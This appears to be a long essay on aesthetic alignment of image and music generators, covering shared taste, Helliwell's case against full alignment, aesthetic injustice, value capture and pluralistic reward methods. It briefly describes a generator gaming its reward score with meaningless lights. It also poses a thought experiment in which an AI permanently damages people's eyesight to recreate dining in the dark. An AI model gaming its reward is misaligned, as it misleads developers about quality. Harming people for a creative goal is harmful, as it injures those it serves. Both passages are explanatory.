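Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, asked participants to rate how appealing they found pictures of several kinds, then compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. People agreed much more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and works of art. The researchers suggest that faces and landscapes matter in similar ways to most people, while responses to art depend more on personal experience.

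Comparing one person with a group average makes agreement look higher than comparing two people does. Suppose that each rating has a part that everyone shares and a part that is personal. If two people's ratings have a correlation of ρ, then

correlation between one person and the average of a large group ≈ √ρ

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.25, each person's ratings still correlate at about 0.5 with the group average. A model that predicted the average perfectly would explain only a quarter of the variation in any one person's ratings.

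A model like the LAION predictor, which learned mostly from ratings of photographs, may predict people's taste in landscape photographs fairly well because that taste is widely shared. It is unlikely to be as accurate for abstract paintings, because people agree less about them. Vessel and colleagues didn't compare cultures, so their experiments can't show whether people in different countries agree about landscapes.

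These experiments give evidence of some regularities in perception and a few widely shared preferences, such as the dislike of roughness, but not of a detailed common standard for art. They can't settle the dispute between Hume and his critics, because Hume never claimed that untrained people would agree.

### Helliwell's argument against full alignment

Even if developers could identify a common taste, they might not want a model to match it completely. The philosopher Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, makes this case. The value alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems share human values, and most discussions of it concern moral values and possible superintelligent systems. Her argument has roughly five steps:

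1. The problem covers all human values, and aesthetic values are among them.
2. An AI system could therefore be misaligned with people's taste even if it never did anything immoral.
3. People's current preferences are an unreliable guide to aesthetic value, because people have rejected art that they later came to prize.
4. A system that fully matched current preferences would not make such art.
5. So people should not want full alignment in aesthetics.

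Helliwell explains the second step in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*. Some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the opposite. Such a system might learn from people's love of landscape paintings that they like green, when they actually like the trees. It might also keep making nearly identical pictures after people would have grown bored of them. These examples are speculative, since sorting pictures isn't the same as valuing them. The reward models whose scores conflicted with specialists' judgments of Chinese painting are better evidence that a model can learn the wrong standard.

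For the third step, the podcast's hosts mention Vincent van Gogh and the hostile reception in 1913 of Igor Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. Helliwell agrees that if AI gives people exactly what they think they want, "we're going to miss out on the possibility for things like Van Gogh". She also suggests that AI could add aesthetic values of its own. Some artists enjoyed the extra fingers and misplaced features in early generated images because a person wouldn't have made those mistakes.

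Helliwell presents her conclusion as support for the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate value alignment thesis, which holds that AI should share some human values without following every human preference all the time. When values clash, it requires more than alignment. Peterson's reason is that people can be wrong about what is good for them or for humanity. Most people would like to be rich, for instance, but a system devoted to making them rich could do a lot of damage. Helliwell adds that people can also misjudge what is valuable in matters of taste.

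She doesn't want AI to ignore moral values for the sake of art. In one of her thought experiments, an AI system learns that some people enjoy eating in the dark because it heightens their other senses, so it permanently damages their eyesight to create a similar experience. The idea is creative, but nobody should want a system that acts on it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the third step to the fourth. One of the hosts asks whether innovative art might satisfy values that people already had, such as beauty or complexity, in a way they hadn't yet learned to recognise. If so, a system fully aligned with those deeper values could have written *The Rite of Spring*. Helliwell replies that AI can't learn values that people don't know they have, but says she would concede the point if someone solved that problem.

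An article from DeepMind (2020) makes a similar distinction for alignment in general. People's choices can rest on false information, and people who face poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. The article therefore recommends that AI respond to underlying interests and values as well as existing preferences. Helliwell's argument works well against a model that only imitates recorded choices, but is less convincing against one that could work out what people would value with more experience. Most of the datasets in the earlier sections encourage imitation.

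### Novelty and what users ask for

The argument doesn't justify ignoring users. Someone who asks a music generator for a lullaby probably has a child to put to sleep, whereas Stravinsky's audience hadn't asked him for one. A model can depart from average taste and still do what its user asked. Some of the image generators that Guo and colleagues tested instead followed average taste even when asked for ugly pictures.

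On a narrower reading, Helliwell's argument permits only novelty that people can come to value. But most rejected art is never admired, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which works will be. If one unpopular style in a hundred later becomes admired, a generator that picks unpopular styles at random will pick one that stays unadmired 99 times out of 100. Van Gogh's success therefore supports leaving room for experiments, but gives little guidance on which to try.

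People may also come to like something just because they encounter it often. The Tsimane' findings suggest that a taste for consonance can grow with exposure, and a taste for glossy pictures might too. If eventual approval were enough, a developer could justify any default by showing it to people for long enough. A better test would be whether people still value the new work after they have practised judging it and compared it with alternatives, which are two of Hume's qualifications for a critic.

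How much novelty is appropriate also depends on the system's job. Zhi-Xuan and Carroll (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and are negotiated by the people affected, rather than the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. An illustration tool for a medical textbook should then produce few surprises, while a system that an artist uses to explore ideas could produce many. When a user types only "a poem", a model could offer an unfamiliar form alongside a conventional one, since the user would lose little by ignoring the unfamiliar one.

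### Aesthetic injustice

Helliwell is mainly concerned with what people could gain from unfamiliar art. In *Aesthetic Injustice* (2024), the philosopher Dominic McIver Lopes asks what people owe each other when different aesthetic cultures meet. An aesthetic culture is a group whose members share practices of making and appreciating things, and standards for doing it well. Ghazal singers, their teachers and their listeners are an example. Different cultures pursue different aesthetic values, and Lopes doesn't think they need to settle on one set.

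According to Lopes, an aesthetic injustice is a large-scale social arrangement that harms people in their aesthetic lives by undermining an interest in diversity or an interest in autonomy. The first requires that cultures with different aesthetic values continue to exist, and the second requires that the members of a culture be able to shape it themselves. A music industry that made it hard for ghazal singers to work by their own standards might be an injustice in this sense, but one bad imitation of a ghazal would not be.

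A change can serve one of the two interests, diversity and autonomy, without serving the other. If ghazal singers decide to adopt the sound of Western pop, the world's music may become less diverse, but the singers have exercised their autonomy. If they adopt it because every affordable music tool pushes them towards it, both diversity and autonomy suffer. A company could train a model to make excellent traditional ghazals while deciding on its own which singers and rules counted as authentic. That might preserve the style but would leave the singers with less control over it.

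Lopes's account therefore implies that members of each tradition would need a say in the criteria and in whether to build the model at all, as well as a role in rating. If a developer writes the question, picks the examples and averages the answers, the raters may have very little influence on the standard. But the members may disagree with one another. A court musician, a film composer and a teenager who posts ghazals online could all claim to speak for the ghazal.

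The experiment in which an AI assistant made Indian writers sound more American illustrates the concern, but one study of short texts doesn't prove an injustice in Lopes's sense. Researchers would also need evidence that such tools had changed how a community writes and that its members had no practical way to resist the change.

### Value capture

Value capture, the idea that Guo and colleagues borrowed from C. Thi Nguyen, shows how a standard can narrow without anyone imposing it. In Nguyen's account, a person starts with rich and subtle values, or is still developing them, and then enters a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number. The simplified version then takes over in the person's decisions. A student who loves learning may end up caring mainly about grades, and a writer mainly about likes.

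Numbers are attractive because they are clear and easy to compare. An art school, an advertising agency and a software company can all understand that one picture scored 6.5 and another 5.2, though they might never agree on what makes a picture good. They can all use the score because it leaves out details that only one of them would care about. Nguyen worries that people who adopt such a number give up the chance to adjust their values to their own lives.

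Value capture occurs only when developers start to treat a higher score as the goal, which makes it different from the better-known problem of gaming a measure. A generator that adds meaningless lights to raise its reward score has gamed the measure, but its developers may still want beautiful pictures. Ban and colleagues avoided value capture when they noticed that their model's pictures were getting worse while its score was still rising. Researchers who report the share of images scoring above 6.5 as "quality" may be closer to value capture, or they may just be using a convenient shortcut.

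An aesthetic score based on people's ratings can conflict with all three accounts of taste. Hume's critic may see something the raters missed, Kant's individual judge may find a poem beautiful when a hundred others don't, and one of Lopes's aesthetic cultures may prize a quality, such as the buzz of a tanpura, that the score counts as a defect. A score can still help a developer find broken images among millions. The danger grows when developers also use it to decide which training data to keep, which outputs to reward and which model to release, because then nobody has to look at the pictures and judge whether they are good.

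## Proposals for models that serve several traditions of taste

If people only partly agree about art, a developer can build a model that serves several standards instead of one. Researchers call this pluralistic alignment. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three forms of it. They write mainly about language models and people's opinions, but they expect the definitions to work for other AI systems too.

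### Three kinds of pluralism

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a request. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model faithfully follows a specified perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

Suppose a user asks for a poem about rain. An Overton-pluralistic model might offer a haiku, a ghazal, a free-verse poem and rhymed quatrains. A steerable model would write a good ghazal if the user asked for one. A distributionally pluralistic model would write a single poem each time, but over thousands of requests its mix of forms would match the preferences of, say, Indian poetry readers.

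Each aim needs adjusting for art. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A poem in a form with only a few thousand readers could fail that test, so it would be better to ask whether people who know the form accept the poem. They also allow one response to combine all the reasonable answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives in one response. Combining opinions in a summary can be useful, but a poem that mixes the haiku and the ghazal is probably not a good example of either form, so a model should usually write them separately.

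The anti-aesthetic prompts tested steerability, and some image generators did badly. Steerability also depends on the user knowing what to ask for, so someone who has never heard of ghazals can't request one.

Distributional pluralism requires the developer to choose a population for the model to match, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open-ended requests nobody knows how often people would give each answer. The user also gets a random draw from that population's answers, which may suit a company that needs a thousand varied illustrations but could annoy someone who wants one birthday poem.

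### Dividing the output between two groups

In the earlier example, 60% of raters (group A) choose portrait X over portrait Y 90% of the time, and the other 40% (group B) choose Y 90% of the time. The table compares ordinary training on their pooled votes (β = 0.1) with the alternatives. The third and fourth columns show how often members of each group get the portrait they would have chosen.

| Method | How often it gives X | Group A | Group B | What it needs to know |
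|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pooled votes | 96% | 87% | 13% | Votes |
| One reward per group | Nearly always for A, almost never for B | 90% | 90% | Raters' groups and the user's group |
| Sampling in proportion to votes | 58% | 56% | 44% | Votes |
| Maximising the worse-off group's satisfaction | 50% | 50% | 50% | Raters' groups |
| Showing both portraits | Always, alongside Y | 100% | 100% | Which portraits to include |

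If a model gives X with probability x, members of group A get their choice with probability 0.1 + 0.8x and members of group B with probability 0.9 − 0.8x. The two are equal at x = 0.5, and any other value leaves one group below 50%. The equal shares don't depend on the sizes of the groups, so group B would get half the output even if it made up 1% of users.

Both compromises help group B only by giving group A less of what it wants. Knowing the user's group helps far more than any rule for sharing the output between the groups. Showing both portraits works best, and the user only has to glance at them. Showing several options is harder with songs, because comparing four takes several minutes.

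Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developed the method that maximises the worse-off group's satisfaction. The developer doesn't need to know the raters' groups in advance, only which choices came from the same person:

1. Start with one reward model for each group that the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
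3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the groups settle.
5. Train the generator, at each step improving its output for the group that is currently worst off.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on text, using GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, a single reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and only 42% of the smaller group's. The new method sorted every simulated rater into the correct group after four rounds, though real people are unlikely to divide so neatly into two groups. In one test, the resulting model beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standard and 60% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward, based on equal numbers of raters from both groups, won 56% and 52%.

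*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) also questions whether the method still protects a minority that supplies few ratings. *MPO* (2025) warns that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing them can make training unstable. Bradley-Terry scores also have no fixed zero, so adding 1 to all of group A's scores would leave its preferences unchanged but cut X's share from 50% to about 27%. A developer can avoid this by comparing how often each group gets its choice, as in the table.

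Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a proportional rule that needs only the votes. For each option, they find uᵢ, the lowest share of votes it gets against any rival. The option can't be the favourite of more people than that, because anyone whose favourite it was would always vote for it. The rule then produces each option with probability

pᵢ = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

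With only two portraits, this is each portrait's share of the votes. Kim and colleagues tried the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary training chose films that beat a randomly picked film 78% of the time, but it never recommended some people's favourite. The proportional rule's choices did so only 60% of the time, but every film got at least 49% of a share proportional to its number of fans.

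Neither method solves the problem Krea complained about. In the earlier example, the fashion enthusiast and the minimalist each score their own favourite 3, the other's favourite 0 and the glossy picture 2. An even mix of the two favourites gives each person an average score of 1.5, while the glossy picture gives both 2. A generator trained to help whoever is worse off would therefore make the glossy picture about 99% of the time at β = 0.1, more than the 91% from pooled votes.

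If both people always voted for the picture they scored higher, Kim and colleagues' rule would do better but still produce the glossy picture a third of the time. Each picture would get exactly half the votes against each of the others, so no one could tell from the votes that the glossy one is neither person's favourite. A developer who wants variety has to aim for it separately, as Krea did with its diversity reward.

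### The Community Alignment dataset

All of these methods depend on choices that reveal how people differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models' answers vary enough to reveal those differences. For the study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and picked one of four answers to each.

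One of the four answers was a Llama model's default. The researchers prepared the other three to differ in their values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. Most requests used one of two scales, the first running from traditional to secular values and the second from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. Almost all of the English answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, and the models' range covered only 41% of people's scores. People in every country varied far more than the models did.

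Some of that variety is probably chance. If the requests were split evenly between the two scales, each person's position on a scale was based on about seven choices. Someone picking at random among the three prepared answers would typically land about 0.15 from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's score averaged about three times as many answers, which would make the models look more alike than the people. But chance doesn't explain why all the models were on the same side.

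Raters usually choose between answers that a model has written, so the range of those answers matters for preference data. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases, and at least one emphasised security in 30%. When Zhang and colleagues told the model to write all four together and make them "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

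They also trained models on both sorts of data. Fine-tuning towards a given set of values barely worked with independent answers, even when these came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers from one model, the fine-tuned versions beat the original about 70% to 90% of the time. A judge model both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment supports collecting deliberately varied answers but doesn't show that people would prefer the trained models.

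Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% of all comparisons include the rater's explanation for the choice. The median rater made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore study how one person chooses across many prompts and how several people disagree about the same answers, whereas HPDv2's training data allows only the first kind of study.

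The dataset covers answers in a conversation, and its scales measure values rather than taste. A person's religious views are little guide to whether they like rhyme, and a model told to vary its values might write four rhymed quatrains with four different attitudes to rain. The method of making candidates does carry over to art. A developer could have a language model expand "a portrait of a woman" into four prompts for very different styles before anyone votes, although this would help only with styles the generator can already make.

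### Learning one person's taste in pictures

Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, made candidate images in a similar way for a test called PIGBench. GPT-4o turned each simple prompt into four detailed ones that differed in style and content, an image generator made pictures from them, and people ranked the pictures by personal preference. The test has 75 user records, each covering 5 to 15 sets of pictures.

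The reward model PIGReward infers what each person pays attention to. It first writes an explanation for each of the person's past choices. It then uses these explanations to derive criteria for a new pair of pictures, scores both pictures on each criterion and combines the scores. A user could read the criteria and correct them, but a plausible explanation can still be wrong. For example, the model may attribute a choice to a picture's calm colours when the person chose it for its lake.

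Lee and colleagues report that PIGReward predicted people's choices better than existing methods. On PIGBench, PickScore was right 52% of the time and ImageReward 36%, compared with 50% for guessing. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 53 pairs, so all but the largest differences could be due to chance.

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected far more data on each image. Some 200 people gave about 70,000 ratings to about 5,000 images from FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, with fifteen people rating each image. They trained a model called PAMELA to predict a particular person's rating from the image, the prompt, personal details such as age and gender, and what it had learned from that person's earlier ratings.

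For a new user, PAMELA starts with a few rated pictures. If vᵢ is a picture's embedding and rᵢ is the user's rating, the user's profile is a weighted average:

profile = (r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + … + rₙvₙ) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

PAMELA then finds which of its 156 training raters have profiles most similar to the user's and blends what it learned about them. If none of those raters shared the user's taste, PAMELA would still describe the user as a mixture of people with other tastes. The formula also handles dislikes poorly when every rating is a positive number, so a user who had seen only glossy pictures and disliked them all would still get a glossy profile.

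PAMELA was right 66.3% of the time when predicting which of two pictures a new user would rate higher, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives a picture the same score for every user, and 51.1% for the LAION predictor. Some of the two-point lead over HPSv3 may come from PAMELA's training on other pictures and raters from the same collection, rather than from knowing the user. Maerten and colleagues also report that people preferred pictures optimised for their own taste to pictures optimised for someone else's.

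*Personalize at Test Time* describes a simpler method, which represents a user's taste as five weights on existing scores:

personal score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

The five scores measure match with the prompt, colourfulness, and appeal according to the LAION predictor, HPS and PickScore. The fitted weights predicted people's choices better than any single score did. But the method only reweights existing standards and can't add a new one, so two Mughal miniatures with the same five scores will tie for every user, including an expert who can see that one is much better.

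### Reference pictures and sliders

A user can also convey a taste by supplying a picture. *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model that takes images as input lists keywords for the picture's style, emotion, theme and visual elements. The model then expands the user's prompt to match, and the image generator uses both the expanded prompt and the keywords.

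More than 20 people compared the results of seven methods and judged which best captured the reference picture. Li and colleagues' system got 53.2% of the votes. ViPer, an earlier system that normally learns a user's taste from written comments on pictures, came second with 15.8%. The researchers gave ViPer their own keywords instead of comments, so the comparison tested only how well ViPer applied a taste.

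A single picture can't show what someone likes about it. In one example, the prompt was for a boy wearing a hat, and the hat became a sombrero because the keywords from the reference picture included "Mexican" as well as "Pixar style". Li and colleagues present this as better alignment, but a user who liked the colours of an animated film may not have wanted Mexican dress. Several reference pictures with the same style and different subjects would make the user's taste clearer.

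The keywords also depend on the model's instructions, which for style list movements such as Expressionism, Surrealism and Cubism. The researchers' examples of themes include Hinduism and Buddhism. The system might therefore treat a Mughal miniature as a picture with an Indian theme and miss its approach to line and composition.

*AttriCtrl* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives users sliders from 0 to 1 for brightness, detail, realism and safety. Users don't have to reveal their identity, their history or a favourite picture. AttriCtrl adds a small network that turns each slider's value into extra input for the image generator, which stays unchanged.

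The researchers had to define each quality in a way a computer could measure. Brightness is the average brightness of the pixels. Detail is the entropy of the grey levels, where pₖ is the share of pixels with grey level k:

detail = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

This formula doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so scrambling a picture into noise would leave its detail score unchanged. An ink painting on mostly blank paper would score low however fine its brushwork. For realism, the researchers compare the picture with descriptions of a real photograph and of a cartoon, illustration or painting. Lowering the realism slider moves a picture away from photography but doesn't determine whether it looks more like a cartoon or a miniature.

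Ten people judged sequences of pictures made with rising slider values. They chose AttriCtrl's sequence as the most natural 85.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the best alternative. The sliders were much less accurate at reaching a particular value:

| Quality | Average error with AttriCtrl | Average error with a number in the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brightness | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Realism | 0.25 | 0.27 |
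| Safety | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Detail | 0.36 | 0.41 |

If the requested values were evenly spread, a generator that always produced the middle value would have an average error of 0.25, and one that picked values uniformly at random would have an average error of 0.33. AttriCtrl therefore seems useful for making a picture brighter or more detailed, but a user can't rely on the picture to match the number on the slider, and no setting of the four sliders specifies a tradition.

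### Standards set by practitioners

The methods so far learn from whoever supplies the choices. For a particular tradition, the people who practise it could set the standard. With the ghazal, this might work as follows:

1. Singers, poets and experienced listeners choose the recordings and explain what each is a good example of.
2. They write the criteria, separating rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as the rhyme scheme, from matters of taste.
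3. They compare the model's songs, and the developer keeps each person's judgement as well as the average.
4. They decide whether the model is good enough to release, or whether to release it at all.

The 2026 workshops that Prasad and colleagues described included part of this process, since participants chose the training pictures and what to make with the resulting models. But nobody measured how well the models met the participants' standards.

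Experts tested HanMoVLM, the model that judges Chinese painting, but its training scores came largely from auction prices and another model. A project that combined the workshops' control over data with HanMoVLM's expert testing would come closer to a standard set by practitioners.

Practitioners of a small tradition could run such a test, because about 100 independent comparisons are enough to estimate, within roughly ten percentage points, how often they prefer one model to another. Training a reward model from scratch would take far more comparisons, but practitioners could still use the test to reject a bad model or choose between several.

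Choosing the practitioners is harder. A panel of established masters might mark down every innovation and keep the tradition as it was in their youth. A developer could recruit more than one panel and report where they disagree. Applying a panel's criteria only when a user asks for traditional work would also help, so that a request to combine a ghazal with electronic dance music, for example, isn't judged by the masters' standards.

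### Nationality, identity and disagreement within groups

Developers may misidentify traditions of taste if they rely on a rater's country, which many datasets record. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, warn that country, language, values and practices aren't interchangeable proxies for culture. Hindustani and Carnatic music both come from India, and Persian miniatures influenced painters well beyond Iran. In the Community Alignment survey, people within each country were spread across both scales.

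A country's average can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give an example that also applies to music. Suppose that older listeners choose a traditional ghazal over a pop version 80% of the time, younger listeners do so 20% of the time, and the two groups are the same size. A model that gives older listeners the traditional version 20% of the time and younger listeners 80% of the time matches the overall average of 50%, but reverses both groups' preferences.

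A developer can respond by letting users name a tradition and by using nationality only to check who supplied the ratings. People within a tradition would still disagree. A separate reward model for ghazal listeners, for example, would average the tastes of court musicians and film composers, just as a general reward model averages everyone's.

Dividing people into ever smaller groups eventually fails because each group has too little data. If 60% of 100 raters prefer a song, the true share is probably within about ten points of that. With ten raters, the margin is about 30 points, so the group could easily have the opposite preference. Grouping raters by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, at least avoids assuming that a demographic label explains their taste. For a ghazal, a developer could also use shared criteria for the form and leave the rest to each user.

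A related objection is that a user's identity shouldn't determine the style they get. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by broad attributes can stereotype people. PAMELA's inputs include personal details, and a similar system could learn to give Japanese users ink landscapes they never requested. Such details also may not help, since in *AesBiasBench*, telling models that the viewer was a woman usually made their answers less like women's actual answers.

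Asking users works better than relying on their nationality, as the two portraits show. If 60% of people in a country belong to group A, giving everyone there portrait X matches their choice 58% of the time. If each person first chooses between two similar portraits and the generator follows that choice, the match rate is 82%. After three choices it is 88%, close to the maximum of 90%. A developer could therefore leave nationality out of the model and lose very little. Users who want pictures that reflect their background can still say so.

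Wu and Bodhwani also point out that good personalisation doesn't prove that a model is pluralistic. A service could predict its current users' tastes very well because people with other tastes, such as those who wanted Mughal miniatures, had already left.

### Whether personal profiles narrow taste

A model that follows someone's choices closely may stop showing them anything but their most frequent choice. A member of group A would choose portrait Y over X one time in ten. But if a generator trains on that person's choices alone at β = 0.1, the odds of X over Y become 9¹⁰ to 1, and the person would see Y about once in 3.5 billion pictures.

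Later choices can't correct this, because the user no longer sees the alternatives. Research on consonance among the Tsimane' suggests that exposure may also change what people like. A profile meant to record a user's taste could therefore gradually narrow it.

Personalisation could also widen taste, since someone with an unusual preference would no longer get the general default. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could randomly assign people to use either a generator with a personal profile or an ordinary one for several months, then compare the range of styles they choose from an outside collection.

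A service that shows four pictures at a time could base three on the user's profile and one on something else. The user could easily ignore the fourth, and choosing it would give the service new information about their taste. People's tastes also vary with their mood and task, as Chen and colleagues note in *AttriCtrl*, so it makes sense to let users keep several profiles, as Midjourney does, and switch them off.

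### Consent to the use of a tradition's art

A developer who wants a model to make better ghazals or miniatures will usually look for more training examples. Taylor and colleagues caution that greater "inclusion" in training data could worsen the harms of image generators. LAION gathered its pictures indiscriminately, and the millions of copyrighted works among them led to lawsuits against LAION and Stability AI. Repeating that process with art from neglected traditions would make the dataset more diverse without giving the artists any more say.

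Some artists may also be better off if a model remains bad at their style, since a good imitation of a ghazal might compete with a singer for work and a clumsy one doesn't. Other artists would welcome a better tool, as some of the workshop participants evidently did. A developer can't know which view prevails without asking, and asking means little unless people can refuse. If they refuse, the developer should no longer treat the model's weakness in that style as a fault to fix.

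It's often unclear who can give permission. A living painter can license a picture, but nobody owns a raga, and the makers of old miniatures died centuries ago. Copyright law may allow a company to use a photograph of a ceremonial object even if the community that made the object doesn't want the photograph circulated. A developer could start by paying living artists who agree to specific uses, and consult the relevant communities about older or sacred work. This wouldn't settle who speaks for a tradition, but it would be a better basis than indiscriminate web crawling.

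Some methods need less of a community's work. The maqam instructions for Google's Lyria led the model to produce more quarter tones without new training. A reference picture can guide a single image without entering the training data, although the user may not have the right to use that picture.

Artists can't easily withdraw consent after training, because a work's influence is spread across the model's parameters. A developer could put what the model learns from a tradition into an adapter, a small add-on like those Mehta and colleagues trained for Hindustani and Turkish music. If the artists later withdrew consent, the developer could delete the adapter and leave the rest of the model intact, provided it hadn't already released the adapter publicly.
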